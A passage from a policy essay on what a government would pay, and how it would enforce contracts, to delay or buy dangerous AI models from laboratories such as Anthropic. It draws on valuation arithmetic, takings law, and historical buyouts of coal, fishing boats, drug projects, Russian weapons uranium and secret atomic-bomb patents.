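None of this comes close to $1.5 trillion on its own. If a company's cash earnings grow at a steady rate g forever, the formula simplifies to next year's earnings divided by (r − g). With a discount rate r of 10% and growth g of 4%, Anthropic would need to earn $90 billion next year to justify its listing price, about 13 times its annualized free cash flow for the first half of 2026. Investors evidently expect several years of much faster growth. They may be right, since revenue was 12 times what it had been a year earlier, but a slight change in the appraiser's growth forecast could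 move the valuation by hundreds of billions of dollars.

A single model is easier to value because its life is short. Suppose, for illustration, that a new model would bring in $6 billion more in its first quarter than the company's older models would, and that running it would take half of that, leaving $3 billion. (Anthropic spent just under half its revenue on computing in the second quarter of 2026.) Suppose also that this advantage halves every quarter as competitors catch up and the company's own next model takes over, and that it disappears after a year. Because the forecast is so uncertain, the example uses a discount rate of 5% a quarter, or about 22% a year.

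| Quarter after release | Extra earnings | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| First | $3 billion | $2.9 billion |
| Second | $1.5 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Third | $0.75 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Fourth | $0.375 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Total | $5.625 billion | $5.2 billion |

If the model kept its full advantage for five years, as a patented drug might, it would be worth $37 billion. Rapid replacement removes about 86% of that, leaving $5.2 billion. The model keeps losing value after the sale. Six months into its life, only the last two quarters remain, worth about $1.1 billion, so a government that has spent half a year negotiating should no longer offer $5.2 billion.

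### The price of a six-month delay

A company that agrees to postpone a release keeps its staff, its computers, its older products and the model itself. It loses only what the model would have earned in the meantime. In the example, if competitors keep to their own timetables, a company that delays by six months loses the first two quarters of income, worth $4.2 billion, but can still collect the last two.

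The delay would cost about 0.2% of the $2.28 trillion needed to buy the company, because the government pays for one product and not for the company's entire future. But it would cost about four-fifths of the model's value, which is not much cheaper than buying the model outright, because a model with a year of commercial life earns most of its money early.

The price is much lower if every competitor also waits. The company then gets the same earnings six months later and loses only the cost of waiting, about $0.5 billion at the same discount rate. Three similar companies would together lose about $1.4 billion, a third of what the government would have to pay one company to wait alone. This holds only if customers can't get an equivalent model elsewhere. If a foreign competitor released one after three months, all three companies would have a claim to more.

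The $4.2 billion leaves out several losses that a company would raise in negotiations, and some of them could be far larger:

- Customers who switch to a competitor may not come back. According to Rijo, Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending around nine times as much as a year earlier. Losing one early could cost a great deal later.
- If the contract also bars internal use, the company's research slows down, which delays later models too.
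- The company has to pay for computing it reserved for the launch, whether or not it uses it.
- Researchers may leave for a company that is still releasing models, particularly if they hold shares that fall.

If these together reduced the company's long-run value by 2%, that would be $30 billion at the listing price, about seven times the direct loss. A government should expect the company to claim a loss of this kind and should ask for evidence, but it should not assume the true figure is zero.

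The stock market is unlikely to settle the argument. A loss of $4.2 billion is less than 0.3% of Anthropic's value at listing, or roughly 23 cents a share, and the shares moved by $28 within a week. Anthropic announced its pretraining delay that week and the shares rose, but the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay, because index funds were buying and other news came out.

The government could reduce the cost by paying monthly and stopping when a competitor released an equivalent model. In the example, a contract that ended this way after three months would cost $2.9 billion. The company would want some protection in return, since its model would reach the market after a competitor's.

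### What just compensation covers

In a voluntary sale, a company can hold out for a share of whatever the government hopes to gain. If the government compels the sale, the Constitution requires it to pay just compensation. Courts normally use fair market value, which is what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller on the date of the taking. Because compensation is based on the owner's loss rather than the government's gain, the owner of a $5.2 billion model is due only $5.2 billion, even if withholding the model prevents $20 billion of harm.

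Owners often lose more than the fair market value they are paid. In 1925 the Supreme Court refused to compensate a Maryland family for the corn-canning business they lost when the army took their farmland for a weapons testing ground. The Court reasoned that the government had taken the land, not the business. Customers and suppliers usually get nothing. During the First World War the government requisitioned a steel company's whole output, and a firm with a valuable contract to buy some of it could not recover its loss. Under this approach, a laboratory forced to sell one model might get no compensation for staff who leave, and its customers might get none for the products they had built around the model.

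The rule is more generous to owners when the government takes over the business itself. The army took a laundry in Omaha in 1942 and ran it for several years, during which the owners could not serve their customers. In 1949 the Supreme Court held that compensation should cover the lost value of those customer relationships as well as rent for the building. A temporary takeover of an AI laboratory looks more like the laundry case than the cornfield case, so if the government ran a laboratory for six months, the owners would have a good argument that compensation should cover the customers who left.

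Courts are also wary of speculative profits, and the owner of an unreleased model can offer only forecasts, perhaps supported by the sales of earlier models. A court might accept that evidence for a direct successor to a popular product but reject it for something entirely new. The owner might then get the least for its most unusual model, which could also be the one the government is most worried about. The government would owe interest until it paid, so a long dispute would not necessarily save it money.

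### Value that the government's own plan created or destroyed

A government's plan to buy something can change its price, and courts try to remove this effect. In 1949 the Supreme Court ruled that the owner of a tugboat requisitioned in wartime could not charge extra for a shortage that the government's own demand had caused. By the same principle, if announcing that a property will be taken lowers its value, the government has to pay what the property would have been worth without the announcement.

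It would be hard to work out what an AI company's shares would be worth if no government purchase were expected. If Congress announced that it would buy dangerous models at twice their private value, developers' shares would rise, and a court should ignore the increase. If it threatened to seize them for very little, a court should ignore the fall. But investors react to many government actions at once. On 5 November 2026 the technology-heavy Nasdaq index had its largest one-day fall in 19 months, as investors worried that the Democrats' gains in the midterm elections would bring closer scrutiny of AI. Owners generally bear losses from ordinary regulation, so a court would have to separate losses caused by fear of a purchase from those caused by fear of new rules. Anthropic has about 18 billion shares, so every $10 of disagreement about its share price would change its valuation by $180 billion.

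### Profits that a safety rule would have barred

A company has a weak claim to be paid for sales it could not lawfully have made. If a valid safety rule already forbids a model's release, a willing buyer would pay only for the uses that remain, such as internal research. The Supreme Court has said that an owner cannot claim compensation for losing a use that nuisance law already forbade. In a 1973 case about a cattle ranch, it also held that the government need not pay for the value that grazing permits on neighbouring federal land added to the ranch, because the government could withdraw those permits. A licence to release AI models might get the same treatment if the law made it revocable from the start.

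Setting a price is harder when no rule blocks the model yet but one is plausible. A sensible buyer would discount the price for that risk. If a new rule had a 40% chance of blocking the $5.2 billion model for its whole commercial life, the buyer would pay about 60% of the full value, or $3.1 billion. Each side would bring experts to argue about the probability.

Courts tend to disregard restrictions that officials adopt to lower the price of something they are about to take, so a government that forbids a model's release in order to buy it cheaply may still have to pay the unrestricted price. A general rule covering every developer, adopted for safety reasons and well before any purchase, would be much easier to defend. But such a rule would already have stopped the release, so the government would be paying only for other things it wanted, such as the engineers' help or access to the weights.

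### The most a government should pay

The seller's losses set only the lowest price for a voluntary deal. The highest price depends on the harm the government expects to avert and the benefits the public gives up:

Payment < expected harm averted − benefits forgone

The expected harm averted by a delay is the chance that releasing the model on schedule leads to a catastrophe, multiplied by the share of that risk the delay removes, multiplied by the cost of the catastrophe. A delay removes risk only if somebody uses the time to fix the model or strengthen defences, and only until a competitor releases something equally dangerous.

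Suppose two officials consider the six-month delay, for which the company wants at least $4.2 billion. They agree that the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and that users would lose $3 billion of benefits by waiting, and disagree only about the probabilities.

| | Worried official | Sceptical official |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe if released on schedule | 1% | 0.1% |
| Share of that risk the delay removes | 20% | 5% |
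| Expected harm averted | $20 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Benefits forgone | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| Most the government should pay | $17 billion | Nothing |

The worried official should accept the company's price and would be willing to pay four times as much. The sceptical official should reject the delay even if the company offered it free, because it would cost users $3 billion and avoid only $0.5 billion of expected harm.

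A much smaller disagreement can also reverse the decision. If the worried official keeps every other number the same, the purchase is worthwhile at $4.2 billion as long as the chance of catastrophe is above 0.36%, so the government should buy at 0.4% but not at 0.3%. No existing test of an AI model can distinguish between those two probabilities, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to calculate them from. The company's disputed losses could reverse the decision too. If the company could show that the delay would cost it $30 billion in long-run value, even the worried official could not justify the purchase.

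Buying the whole company requires a much larger reduction in risk. The government would pay $2.28 trillion but would then own a valuable business. If the company kept its first-day market value under public ownership, the net cost would be the premium of about $525 billion. To justify that, the purchase would have to reduce the chance of the $10 trillion catastrophe by more than five percentage points. If withholding models also halved the company's value, the reduction would have to be 14 points. Counting the benefits users would lose would raise both thresholds.

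People who take extinction seriously will object that $10 trillion is far too low. US agencies typically value preventing one death at about $13 million when they assess regulations. At that rate, preventing the deaths of 8.2 billion people would be worth more than $100 quadrillion, and reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million would be worth over $100 billion. Even if only American lives were counted, that reduction would be worth about $4.4 billion, slightly more than the company's price for the delay.

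This objection is strong, since a calculation that leaves out the worst outcome will undervalue caution. But including extinction makes the ceiling nearly useless for choosing between purchases, because almost any measure could plausibly change the chance of extinction by one in a million, in either direction. A purchase that encouraged a careless competitor, for example, might increase it. A government would do better to calculate the ceiling with and without extinction, publish both sets of inputs, and be suspicious of any deal that makes sense only with one particular guess.

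This kind of uncertainty favours a short delay over a large purchase. If the government paid for three months at $2.9 billion and used the time to test the model, it might learn that the model could not do the dangerous things officials feared, or that it could do them easily. Either result would change the estimates much more than further argument would, and the government would not yet have spent $2 trillion.

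## Preventing sellers and newcomers from undoing the purchase

Unlike most buyers, a government that pays a developer to withhold a model cannot judge the purchase by using it. The seller can still build a replacement, competitors can serve the customers the seller gave up, and newcomers can develop dangerous models in the hope that the government will pay them too. Economists have studied similar problems in payments to leave coal in the ground, keep forests standing and stop a country selling its weapons.

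### Buying coal and leaving it in the ground

If a coalition of countries burns less coal to cut emissions, the price falls and countries outside the coalition burn more. If the coalition mines less instead, the price rises and the others mine more. *Buy Coal! A Case for Supply-Side Environmental Policy* (Harstad, 2012) reports that in most estimates, this leakage offsets 5% to 25% of the coalition's own cut in emissions. One long-term study found that it could reach 130%, in which case the policy would increase total emissions.

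Harstad proposes that the coalition buy foreign deposits that are barely worth mining and leave them unmined. Their owners should sell cheaply because they would earn little from mining them. These are also the deposits that owners would start mining if the fuel price rose.

In an illustrative example, a foreign country has six deposits, each able to supply a million tons a year. The world price starts at $60 a ton and rises by $5 for every million tons that leave the market. The coalition closes mines of its own that produce 2 million tons a year.

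| Foreign deposit's mining cost per ton | At the start | Coalition closes its own mines | Coalition also buys three deposits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | Mined | Mined | Mined |
| $40 | Mined | Mined | Mined |
| $58 | Mined | Mined | Bought and closed |
| $64 | Unused | Mined | Bought, stays unused |
| $68 | Unused | Unused | Bought, stays unused |
| $90 | Unused | Unused | Unused |
| World price per ton | $60 | $65 | $75 |
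| Net fall in world supply | None | 1 million tons | 3 million tons |

Without the purchase, the foreign country opens its $64 deposit, which offsets half of the coalition's cut. The purchase prevents any such leakage because the cheapest deposit left to open costs $90 a ton to mine and the price is only $75. At that price, the three deposits would have earned their owner $35 million a year. The owner might accept less, since the higher price also increases its profit on the coal it still mines. If each ton does $30 of harm, the purchase prevents an extra $60 million of harm a year.

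Harstad proves that once no two countries can gain from trading another deposit, the outcome is the best possible for the world as a whole, even though some countries never join the coalition.

Applied to AI, this reasoning suggests that a government should not spend its whole budget on the leading laboratory. Withdrawing the leader's model lets the followers charge more, so they have a reason to hurry. A follower that expects little profit while the leader is in the market should be fairly cheap to buy out, if the government approaches it before the leader withdraws.

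### Why AI developers can create new deposits

Harstad's result depends on a fixed stock of coal. Mining companies can look for deposits but cannot create them. The stock of AI models is not fixed, because anyone with enough computers and skill can create a new one.

Harstad recognises a milder version of this problem. If coal becomes more expensive, countries will search harder for it, and some may search only to sell what they find to the coalition. He suggests buying unexplored areas as well, or paying countries not to search, and accepts that his result is weaker if nobody can write such contracts. In AI, ordinary research is the equivalent of searching, and almost any large data centre could be that of an unexplored area.

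Coal also differs from AI in that each ton in the example does the same damage, so a coalition that buys half of the deposits it wants still gets a useful part of the benefit. With AI, the first release of a model's weights could do most of the harm that ten similar releases would, so failing to buy out one developer out of ten could eliminate most of the purchase's benefit.

Harstad also treats the coalition as a single buyer. When he instead lets identical countries choose whether to join, only two do so if the coalition has to compensate whole countries. Every country may join if the coalition only has to compensate the producers, provided demand for fuel responds less to price than supply does. Governments worried about AI could also have trouble forming a large coalition, since each would benefit from a purchase that another government paid for.

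Computer chips resemble coal deposits more than models do, because each chip can do only so much work at a time and few companies can make the most advanced ones. Paying owners to keep chips idle would therefore be closer to Harstad's policy than buying weights would be. But manufacturers produce new chips every year, and better training methods let developers do more with the chips they have.

### Why buyers wait and owners threaten

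A buyer that wants something left alone has little reason to hurry, because it already has what it wants until the owner acts. *The Market for Conservation and Other Hostages* (Harstad, 2013) uses the example of a tropical forest. In each period, the buyer decides whether to pay for the forest, and if it doesn't, the owner decides whether to cut down the trees or wait.

When the price is high enough to be worth waiting for, neither side can settle on a predictable plan. If the buyer were certain to pay next year, the owner would wait, so the buyer would have no need to pay. If the owner were certain to cut down the trees, the buyer would pay immediately, and the owner would do better to wait for the money. Each side therefore has to keep the other guessing. If the buyer has no costs or benefits from owning the forest apart from saving it, the probabilities in each period are:

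Chance that the buyer pays = C/(P − C) × (1 − δ)/δ

Chance that an unpaid owner cuts = (1 − δ)P/(E − δP)

C is what the owner would earn by cutting the forest, E is what the buyer would lose if it were cut, and P is the forest's price. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of a dollar received next period.

Suppose the timber is worth $10 million to the owner, the standing forest is worth $20 million to the buyer, the price is $15 million and δ is 0.95. In each period, the buyer has about a 10.5% chance of paying. If it does not pay, the owner has about a 13% chance of cutting down the trees. The forest has only a 47% chance of eventually being saved, although both sides would prefer selling it for $15 million to cutting it down.

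Owners sometimes carry out such threats. Harstad cites villagers in Solomon Islands who had agreed to protect dolphins in return for money from a conservation group, but killed as many as 900 when little of the money arrived. In a Roman legend, a woman offered a king nine books of prophecy and burned six before he agreed to pay the original price for the last three.

A laboratory with a dangerous unreleased model is in the same position as the forest's owner. If officials expect it to hold the model back anyway for its own safety reasons, they have little reason to pay, so a careful laboratory could receive less than a reckless one. Harstad also finds that an owner gains by making destruction more profitable, for example by building logging roads, but not by making the forest more valuable to the buyer. A laboratory could similarly improve its chance of being paid by signing up customers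 and reserving computers for a launch.

This deadlock arises because the buyer can avoid negotiating. Harstad notes that the two sides would otherwise agree immediately. A law could make the government negotiate within, say, 30 days of a developer reporting that a model had reached a stated level of danger. If the law also barred release during those 30 days, the developer could not threaten to launch early.

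The government would also have to choose between buying and renting. The published version of *The market for conservation and other hostages* (Harstad, 2016) finds that renting is better only if the owner would gain a lot from using the asset and the buyer would find it expensive to protect. Both conditions seem to fit a frontier model. But *The Conservation Multiplier* (Harstad, 2023) points out that a donor has to pay for conservation in every period, while a lobby that wants exploitation has to pay only once. A government could likewise pay for five years to keep a model's weights private, and a single decision by its successor could then let the developer publish them.

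### Collecting from people who fear a sale

Ukraine inherited 176 intercontinental missiles when the Soviet Union broke up. Neither the United States nor Russia needed the missiles, but both worried that other countries might get them. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) reports that in 1994 the United States gave Ukraine about $900 million in economic aid and money for dismantling weapons, and that Russia was thought to have cancelled a similar amount of Ukrainian debt.

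Jehiel and colleagues then work out how a seller in this position could earn the most. Suppose a hostile country would pay $5 billion for some missiles. The sale would do $8 billion of harm to country A and $6 billion to country B, neither of which wants the missiles for itself. The seller could earn more than $5 billion by asking A for slightly less than $8 billion and B for slightly less than $6 billion, and threatening to sell to the hostile country if either refused. Both would pay, and the seller would collect nearly $14 billion and keep the missiles. In general, if every possible sale would harm the others more than it would benefit the buyer, the seller earns the most by selling to nobody and charging each party according to its "worst fear".

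But the threat may not be believable. If A refused to pay, the seller would make more by keeping the missiles and taking nearly $6 billion from B than by selling them for $5 billion. A might therefore refuse and expect the seller to back down. Jehiel and colleagues assume that the seller can commit in advance to carrying out the threat, and they acknowledge that the seller would collect less otherwise.

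They also assume that there is only one object to sell, which is a bigger problem for AI. Ukraine could not collect payment again for a missile it had already dismantled. A laboratory could take money from two worried governments, secretly sell a copy to a third, and ask for another payment after training its next model. A government can reduce this danger by outlawing foreign sales before it negotiates, which would also make the threat of such a sale less valuable. It would still have to worry about laboratories outside its jurisdiction.

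### Fishing boats and shelved drugs

Hill (2001) told Congress that the US government provided $140 million between 1995 and 2001 to buy fishing boats, permits and gear, because there were too many boats for the available fish. *Commercial Fisheries* (2000), a study by GAO, Congress's audit office, examined buybacks of boats or permits for New England groundfish, Bering Sea pollock and Washington State salmon. These buybacks initially removed between 10% and 24% of fishing capacity.

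Much of the difficulty with fishing buyouts came after the purchase. GAO's *Commercial Fisheries* (2001) warns that idle boats and permits can come back into use unless a programme prevents it. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Fishing* adds that even where no new boats may enter, the remaining owners can make theirs larger or more powerful, known as capital stuffing.

In AI, a technology company that has plenty of chips but has never trained a frontier model closely resembles the owner of an idle permit. A laboratory that accepts a limit on its computing but keeps improving its training methods closely resembles an owner who fits a bigger engine. A buyout that counted only active laboratories, or only chips, would miss some of the capacity that could undo it.

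Drug companies seem to have had more success in stopping projects they bought. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) followed more than 16,000 drug projects over about 25 years. It found that development of acquired projects was 23.4% less likely to continue when the buyer already had, or was developing, a drug that treated the same type of illness in the same way.

For example, Questcor had a monopoly on a type of hormone drug used to treat infantile spasms. In 2013 it bought the US rights to Synacthen, a synthetic competitor, and did not develop it. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that between 5.3% and 7.4% of the acquisitions they studied were of this kind, or about 46 to 63 a year.

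There is good evidence that some buyers intended to stop the overlapping projects, rather than just dropping bad ones. These projects had developed normally before the purchase, and the drop in development also appeared among companies that had only one drug. The drop was concentrated in markets with few competing drugs and where the buyer's patent had a long time left, which is where a new competitor would cost the buyer most. Purchases of overlapping projects also clustered just below the value at which companies had to notify competition regulators.

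Only 22% of the inventors at the purchased companies eventually worked for the buyer. A drug company can probably tolerate this because patents and years of clinical trials make it hard for departing inventors to develop the same drug elsewhere. An AI buyer would have much less protection from engineers who left. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the prospect of a sale may also encourage people to start new drug projects and influence which ones they choose.

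### Weapons uranium

In February 1993 the United States agreed to buy 500 metric tons of highly enriched uranium from dismantled Russian weapons, enough for about 20,000 warheads. Over the next 20 years, Russia diluted the uranium and shipped it to the United States as material for reactor fuel. Centrus Energy's *Megatons to Megawatts* says the two countries completed the programme in December 2013.

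The two governments expected the deal to be worth about $12 billion. Pavlov and Rybachenkov estimate in *Looking Back* that Russia earned as much as $17 billion, while Centrus, the successor to the American company that bought the uranium, describes an $8 billion programme. Part of the gap is probably because, after a change in 1999, the American company paid only for enrichment and Russia could sell the natural uranium component separately.

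The deal was easier to check because the amount of reactor fuel it should produce could be calculated. Weapons uranium is about 90% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and reactor fuel contains 5% or less. Mixing one kilogram of weapons uranium with 29.4 kilograms of uranium containing 1.5% uranium-235 produces 30.4 kilograms at 4.4%. At that ratio, 500 tons of weapons uranium should become 15,200 tons of fuel, which is the total Pavlov and Rybachenkov give.

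American equipment measured the flow and enrichment of the uranium in three pipes, two carrying the ingredients into the mixing point and one carrying the product out. Because mixing does not destroy uranium-235, the measured amounts entering and leaving had to match, at least roughly. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999) notes that the equipment measured flow only to within 20%. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *A Transparent Success* (2013), monitors also used gamma rays to measure the uranium inside containers without opening them, and put tags and seals on canisters before they moved between plants. The monitors took between 2,500 and 3,000 measurements a year.

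The monitoring took years to arrange. GAO found that about a third of the material delivered by the end of 1998 had left Russia without it. The US government had accepted this to get the uranium out of Russia quickly. In October 1996 Russia agreed to stronger monitoring in return for a $100 million advance, but the agreement still gave the Americans no access to the plants that took the warheads apart.

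Russia's uranium deliveries were useful even when unmonitored, because Russia no longer had the uranium it had shipped. A laboratory that delivers its weights may still have other copies, so a buyer of AI models should have its monitoring in place before it pays.

Russia also had little reason to replace what it sold. Analysts believe it had stopped making highly enriched uranium for weapons by the late 1980s, and Pavlov and Rybachenkov cite Western estimates that Russia would still have about 700 tons after the deal. An AI laboratory that sells its best model, by contrast, usually wants to build a better one.

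The deal also provided work for people who might otherwise have sold their skills elsewhere. Thomas Neff, the American researcher who proposed it, wanted the dilution done in Russia to employ as many people there as possible. *Megatons Into Megawatts* (2025) credits the proceeds with helping to stop weapons expertise from spreading. Paying an AI laboratory's engineers would probably be less effective, because competitors would make them better offers than most Russian weapons scientists had in the 1990s.

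### A promise not to rebuild

A contract to buy an AI model should ban the seller from recreating what it sold. Like a veto over release, the ban should cover every model above a danger threshold. It should also apply to the seller's subsidiaries and partners, and the contract should forbid the seller from passing its training methods to any company that hasn't agreed to the same ban.

Individuals are harder to bind by contract than companies. California generally refuses to enforce agreements not to join a competitor, but it makes an exception for owners who sell their business. A buyout of a whole company could therefore probably restrict founders who sold their shares, at least for a time, but not an ordinary engineer who resigned.

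If a seller released a forbidden model, customers would notice immediately and outside testers could measure its abilities. A model built only for the seller's own research would be much harder to detect. Signs might include an unusually large training run, a sudden improvement in the seller's other products, or a report from an employee. The contract should protect employees who make such reports and compensate them for any shares they lose.

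### Audits of computing

Auditing the seller's computers could reveal a hidden attempt to rebuild. The method would resemble the measurements at the uranium plants, but auditors would count chip-hours instead of uranium. A laboratory with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If it reported 50 million for customers, 10 million for permitted research and 2 million for idle time, it would have to explain the other 10 million. Auditors could compare the laboratory's figures with cloud companies' invoices, electricity bills and records from the chips themselves.

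The comparison with uranium has limits. Chip-hours are easy to count, but the count doesn't show what the chips were doing. A laboratory could label training as customer service, and some training is hard to distinguish from customer service. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model spends much of its time generating answers, just as it does for customers. Auditors would need to inspect samples of the work as well as the totals. The seller could also rent computers through another company, so the government would also need reports from the main cloud providers.

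A fixed limit on computing would weaken as training methods improved. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a limit set at half of what a model needs today would block that model now but allow an equivalent one in a year. The contract should let the government lower the limit on a fixed schedule, and the seller would reasonably charge more for accepting this.

### Payment in instalments

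If the government pays everything upfront, the seller can take the money and break its promise. Paying in instalments gives the seller a continuing reason to comply, but if the instalments are equal, that reason weakens as fewer remain. Suppose the government buys a one-year delay in a model's release for $6 billion, paid in 12 monthly instalments of $500 million. By the last month, the seller has only $500 million left to lose. If releasing the model a month early would earn it an extra $1 billion, it will be tempted to release it.

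The government could instead pay $375 million a month and hold back $1.5 billion until the end. The total would be the same, but a seller that broke its promise in the last month would lose $1.875 billion. Each payment should depend on an auditor's confirmation that the seller has complied, because instalments alone don't reveal a breach.

The seller also needs protection against a buyer that stops paying, as South Carolina did with Eli Whitney. The uranium deal had a similar crisis in 1996, when Congress restricted US sales of part of the Russian uranium, so the American company could not pay for that part. Russia later suspended deliveries for more than six months, but the deal could continue much as before once they resumed. If an AI developer responded to a missed payment by publishing its weights, nobody could repair the damage.

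To avoid this, the government could put the whole sum into an account run by an independent trustee. The contract could also require the seller to keep withholding the model for a few months after a missed payment while a court or arbitrator settled the dispute.

### Offers to every laboratory at once

Buying from laboratories one at a time rewards the last one to sell. Suppose three laboratories have similar models and each would earn $4 billion if all three released them. If the government bought two of the models and took them off the market, the third laboratory would earn $9 billion, so it could demand at least that much to sell. If each laboratory expects the other two to sell, all three will ask for $9 billion, and the government will have to pay $27 billion.

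The government could instead offer each laboratory $4.5 billion on condition that all three accept by the same date. If one refuses, all three offers lapse and the laboratories go back to competing, which earns the one that refused only $4 billion. Each should therefore accept, which halves the total cost to $13.5 billion.

This works only if the laboratories believe that the government will let the offers lapse. They might doubt it, much as Ukraine's customers might have doubted its willingness to sell, because a government that feared the models would be tempted to offer more money to the laboratory that refused. Congress could make the condition harder to abandon by writing it into the law that funds the offers. A voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act might give the laboratories the antitrust protection they would need.

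A refusal would be obvious by the deadline. Afterwards, each laboratory would have a strong reason to watch the other two, because a rival's secret release plan would threaten its business. The contract could let any laboratory demand that an independent inspector audit another, so that the laboratories would not see each other's secrets.

The offers would still leave out foreign developers, so the payments should stop when one of them releases an equivalent model.

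### A cut-off date for newcomers

Without a limit on who can sell, a start-up might raise money to train a dangerous model just to sell it to the government. Governments can reduce this risk by paying only developers that had or were training a model above the danger threshold before a certain date.

The cutoff date should be no later than the day the government announces the programme. If officials announced in March that they would buy any eligible model that existed by September, developers would have six months to make one. Applicants could prove their eligibility with computing invoices, training logs and saved versions of the model from before the date. A false claim might show up as a mismatch between the logs and the cloud provider's bills, or as training data that did not exist when the run supposedly happened.

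A newcomer that misses the cut-off date can't expect to sell to the government, but it can still sell to customers, who may be easier to win once the older laboratories have agreed to hold back. Fisheries deal with this by limiting permits, so that a new boat can't replace one the government has bought. An AI buyout would need a similar restriction on releasing equivalent models that also applied to companies that had received no money.

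## Keeping purchased knowledge secret

A purchase can fail even if the laboratory honors its contract, because a thief may copy the weights or an engineer may describe the training methods to a new employer. The United States faced a similar difficulty with the atomic bomb during the Second World War, when it tried to own the technology by patenting it while keeping the patents secret.

### The secret patents for the atomic bomb

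To get a patent, an inventor normally has to publish a description of the invention that is clear enough for a skilled person to build it. In return, the inventor can forbid others to make, use or sell the invention for a limited time. Patents are poorly suited to secret weapons because the description is public.

*This Week in Nuclear History*, a post by the historian Alex Wellerstein, describes how American officials kept secret two patent applications that French physicists had filed for a nuclear reactor. In March 1942 Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, worried that the Patent Office would publish the idea if it granted the applications, and that the government might have to discuss atomic energy in court if it contested them. The patent commissioner, Conway Coe, knew of a First World War law that let him hold an application in secret without deciding it, and Bush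 had him do so.

That summer President Roosevelt ordered officials to control as much of the atomic project as possible through patents, according to the official history (1946) of the Manhattan District, the army organisation that built the bomb. Some early research contracts had let a company keep ownership of its inventions and give the government only a licence. Officials renegotiated these contracts, and the new terms, which applied retroactively, let the government decide who owned each invention. Scientists kept notebooks for the patent lawyers to examine, and a contractor received its final payment only after the lawyers confirmed that it had reported everything.

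By the end of 1946 the lawyers had recorded about 5,600 inventions in 493 classes, covering every stage from mining the ore to the finished bomb. Wellerstein, in *The Secret Patents for the Atomic Bomb*, says these inventions led to some 2,100 secret applications. The Manhattan District says 2,100 were approved for filing and that it had filed about 1,260 in the United States by then, with others in Britain and Canada.

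In an NPR story also published by WVIA (2008), Wellerstein described the programme as "an attempt to get a patent monopoly on an entire brand new industry". Robert Lavender, the navy captain in charge of it, gave the Senate a narrower reason. He expected engineers everywhere to file their own patent applications once the bomb had gone off, and he wanted the government to file first. In *Patents and Atomic Energy*, Newman and Miller remark rather sarcastically that anyone who built a private atomic bomb would have infringed the property of the American people and could have expected a civil suit.

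### Controlling claims at home

The patents were fairly effective against people the government could pressure or take to court. Leo Szilard, a physicist who had worked on chain reactions before the war, hoped his rights would give him more influence over how the army ran the project. General Leslie Groves, its military head, told him to sign them over or leave, and Szilard signed. The French applicants were still pursuing their claim in 1959, when a court rejected it because their description was too vague to teach anyone how to build a reactor. Wellerstein thinks this was a little unfair, since the Patent Office would probably have granted the applications in 1939 if they had concerned any other industry.

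In 1946 Congress replaced this improvised system with the Atomic Energy Act, which created the civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The act barred patents on inventions useful only for producing fissionable material (the explosive or fuel) or for atomic weapons, and revoked existing ones in return for just compensation. If an invention also had other uses, the owner kept the patent rights for those uses. A vacuum pump maker, for instance, could no longer use its patent to stop another licensed company from supplying pumps for uranium plants, but it could still enforce the patent in every other industry.

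Because of the bar, government lawyers who later wanted to patent parts of the first bombs had to describe those parts as if they had general uses. In 1967 the Patent Office granted a patent on a pressure switch for "airborne ordnance devices", but Wellerstein points out that its drawing plainly shows the wiring of an atomic bomb.

A Patent Compensation Board considered what inventors should receive, weighing the invention's usefulness and novelty, what it had cost to develop, how far public money had paid for it, and how much the atomic programme had used it. These criteria were sensible, but claimants had great difficulty proving their case because the AEC held the evidence of how it had used an invention, and much of that evidence was secret. Bennett Boskey, one of the AEC's own lawyers, admitted that an applicant had to proceed largely without the relevant information and could not cross-examine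 witnesses about secret methods.

### Fermi's award

*For Slow Neutrons, Slow Pay* (Turchetti, 2006) describes the best-documented claim, made by Enrico Fermi and his colleagues. In Rome in 1934, they found that paraffin slowed neutrons, making them much more likely to react with the atoms they hit. They received an American patent on the process in 1940. Two years later, Fermi's team in Chicago used slow neutrons to run the first nuclear reactor.

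Fermi signed over 18 wartime inventions to the government for a token dollar, but the Rome patent was older than the project, so officials promised to pay for it. In October 1945 Bush and the inventors' agent, Gabriello Giannini, agreed on about $900,000, but no payment followed. The new act passed the matter to the AEC, which took until 1948 to write its rules and until 1949 to set up a working board.

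Giannini formally claimed $1 million plus $100,000 for each of the nine years left on the patent. Boskey replied that the process was not essential to making fissionable material. He added that some of the inventors were still Italian citizens, that the peace treaty with Italy might bar their claims, and that Fermi should not be making a claim while he sat on one of the AEC's advisory committees. In August 1950, against Fermi's wishes, Giannini sued for $10 million to force a settlement. Less than a month later one of the inventors, Bruno Pontecorvo, fled to the Soviet Union.

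After that, the other inventors were willing to accept almost any offer. In 1953 the AEC paid $300,000, a third of the sum discussed in 1945. Physics Today's *Patent Claim Settled* (1953) reports that this covered the partial loss of the patent and the government's earlier use of it. Each inventor got around $28,000 after tax, except Pontecorvo, whose share the AEC kept in a bank account. Four chemists and physicists who had discovered how to make and purify plutonium got more, receiving $100,000 each in 1955, though Wellerstein thinks a commercial buyer would have paid far more.

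Turchetti works mainly from the inventors' papers and clearly sympathises with them. Even so, the $300,000 seems a poor measure of the patent's worth, because the buyer had written the rules, held the evidence and was already using the invention. An AI company selling secret methods to a government should expect the same disadvantage. It could reasonably insist on an independent tribunal and lawyers cleared to see the secret evidence.

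### Why the patents did not stop the Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. American patents could not have prevented this because they had no legal force in the Soviet Union, just as British patents had none when Soviet engineers copied the Nene jet engine. Picker (2014) notes that a country willing to attack the United States would be unlikely to respect its patents.

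A secret patent application is weaker still, because it gives no right to exclude anyone until the patent is granted by the Patent Office, which publishes patents when it grants them. The government could therefore have secrecy or an enforceable monopoly, but not both. Newman and Miller say that Congress never seriously considered permanently secret patents, and ask readers to imagine the confusion if one ended up in court.

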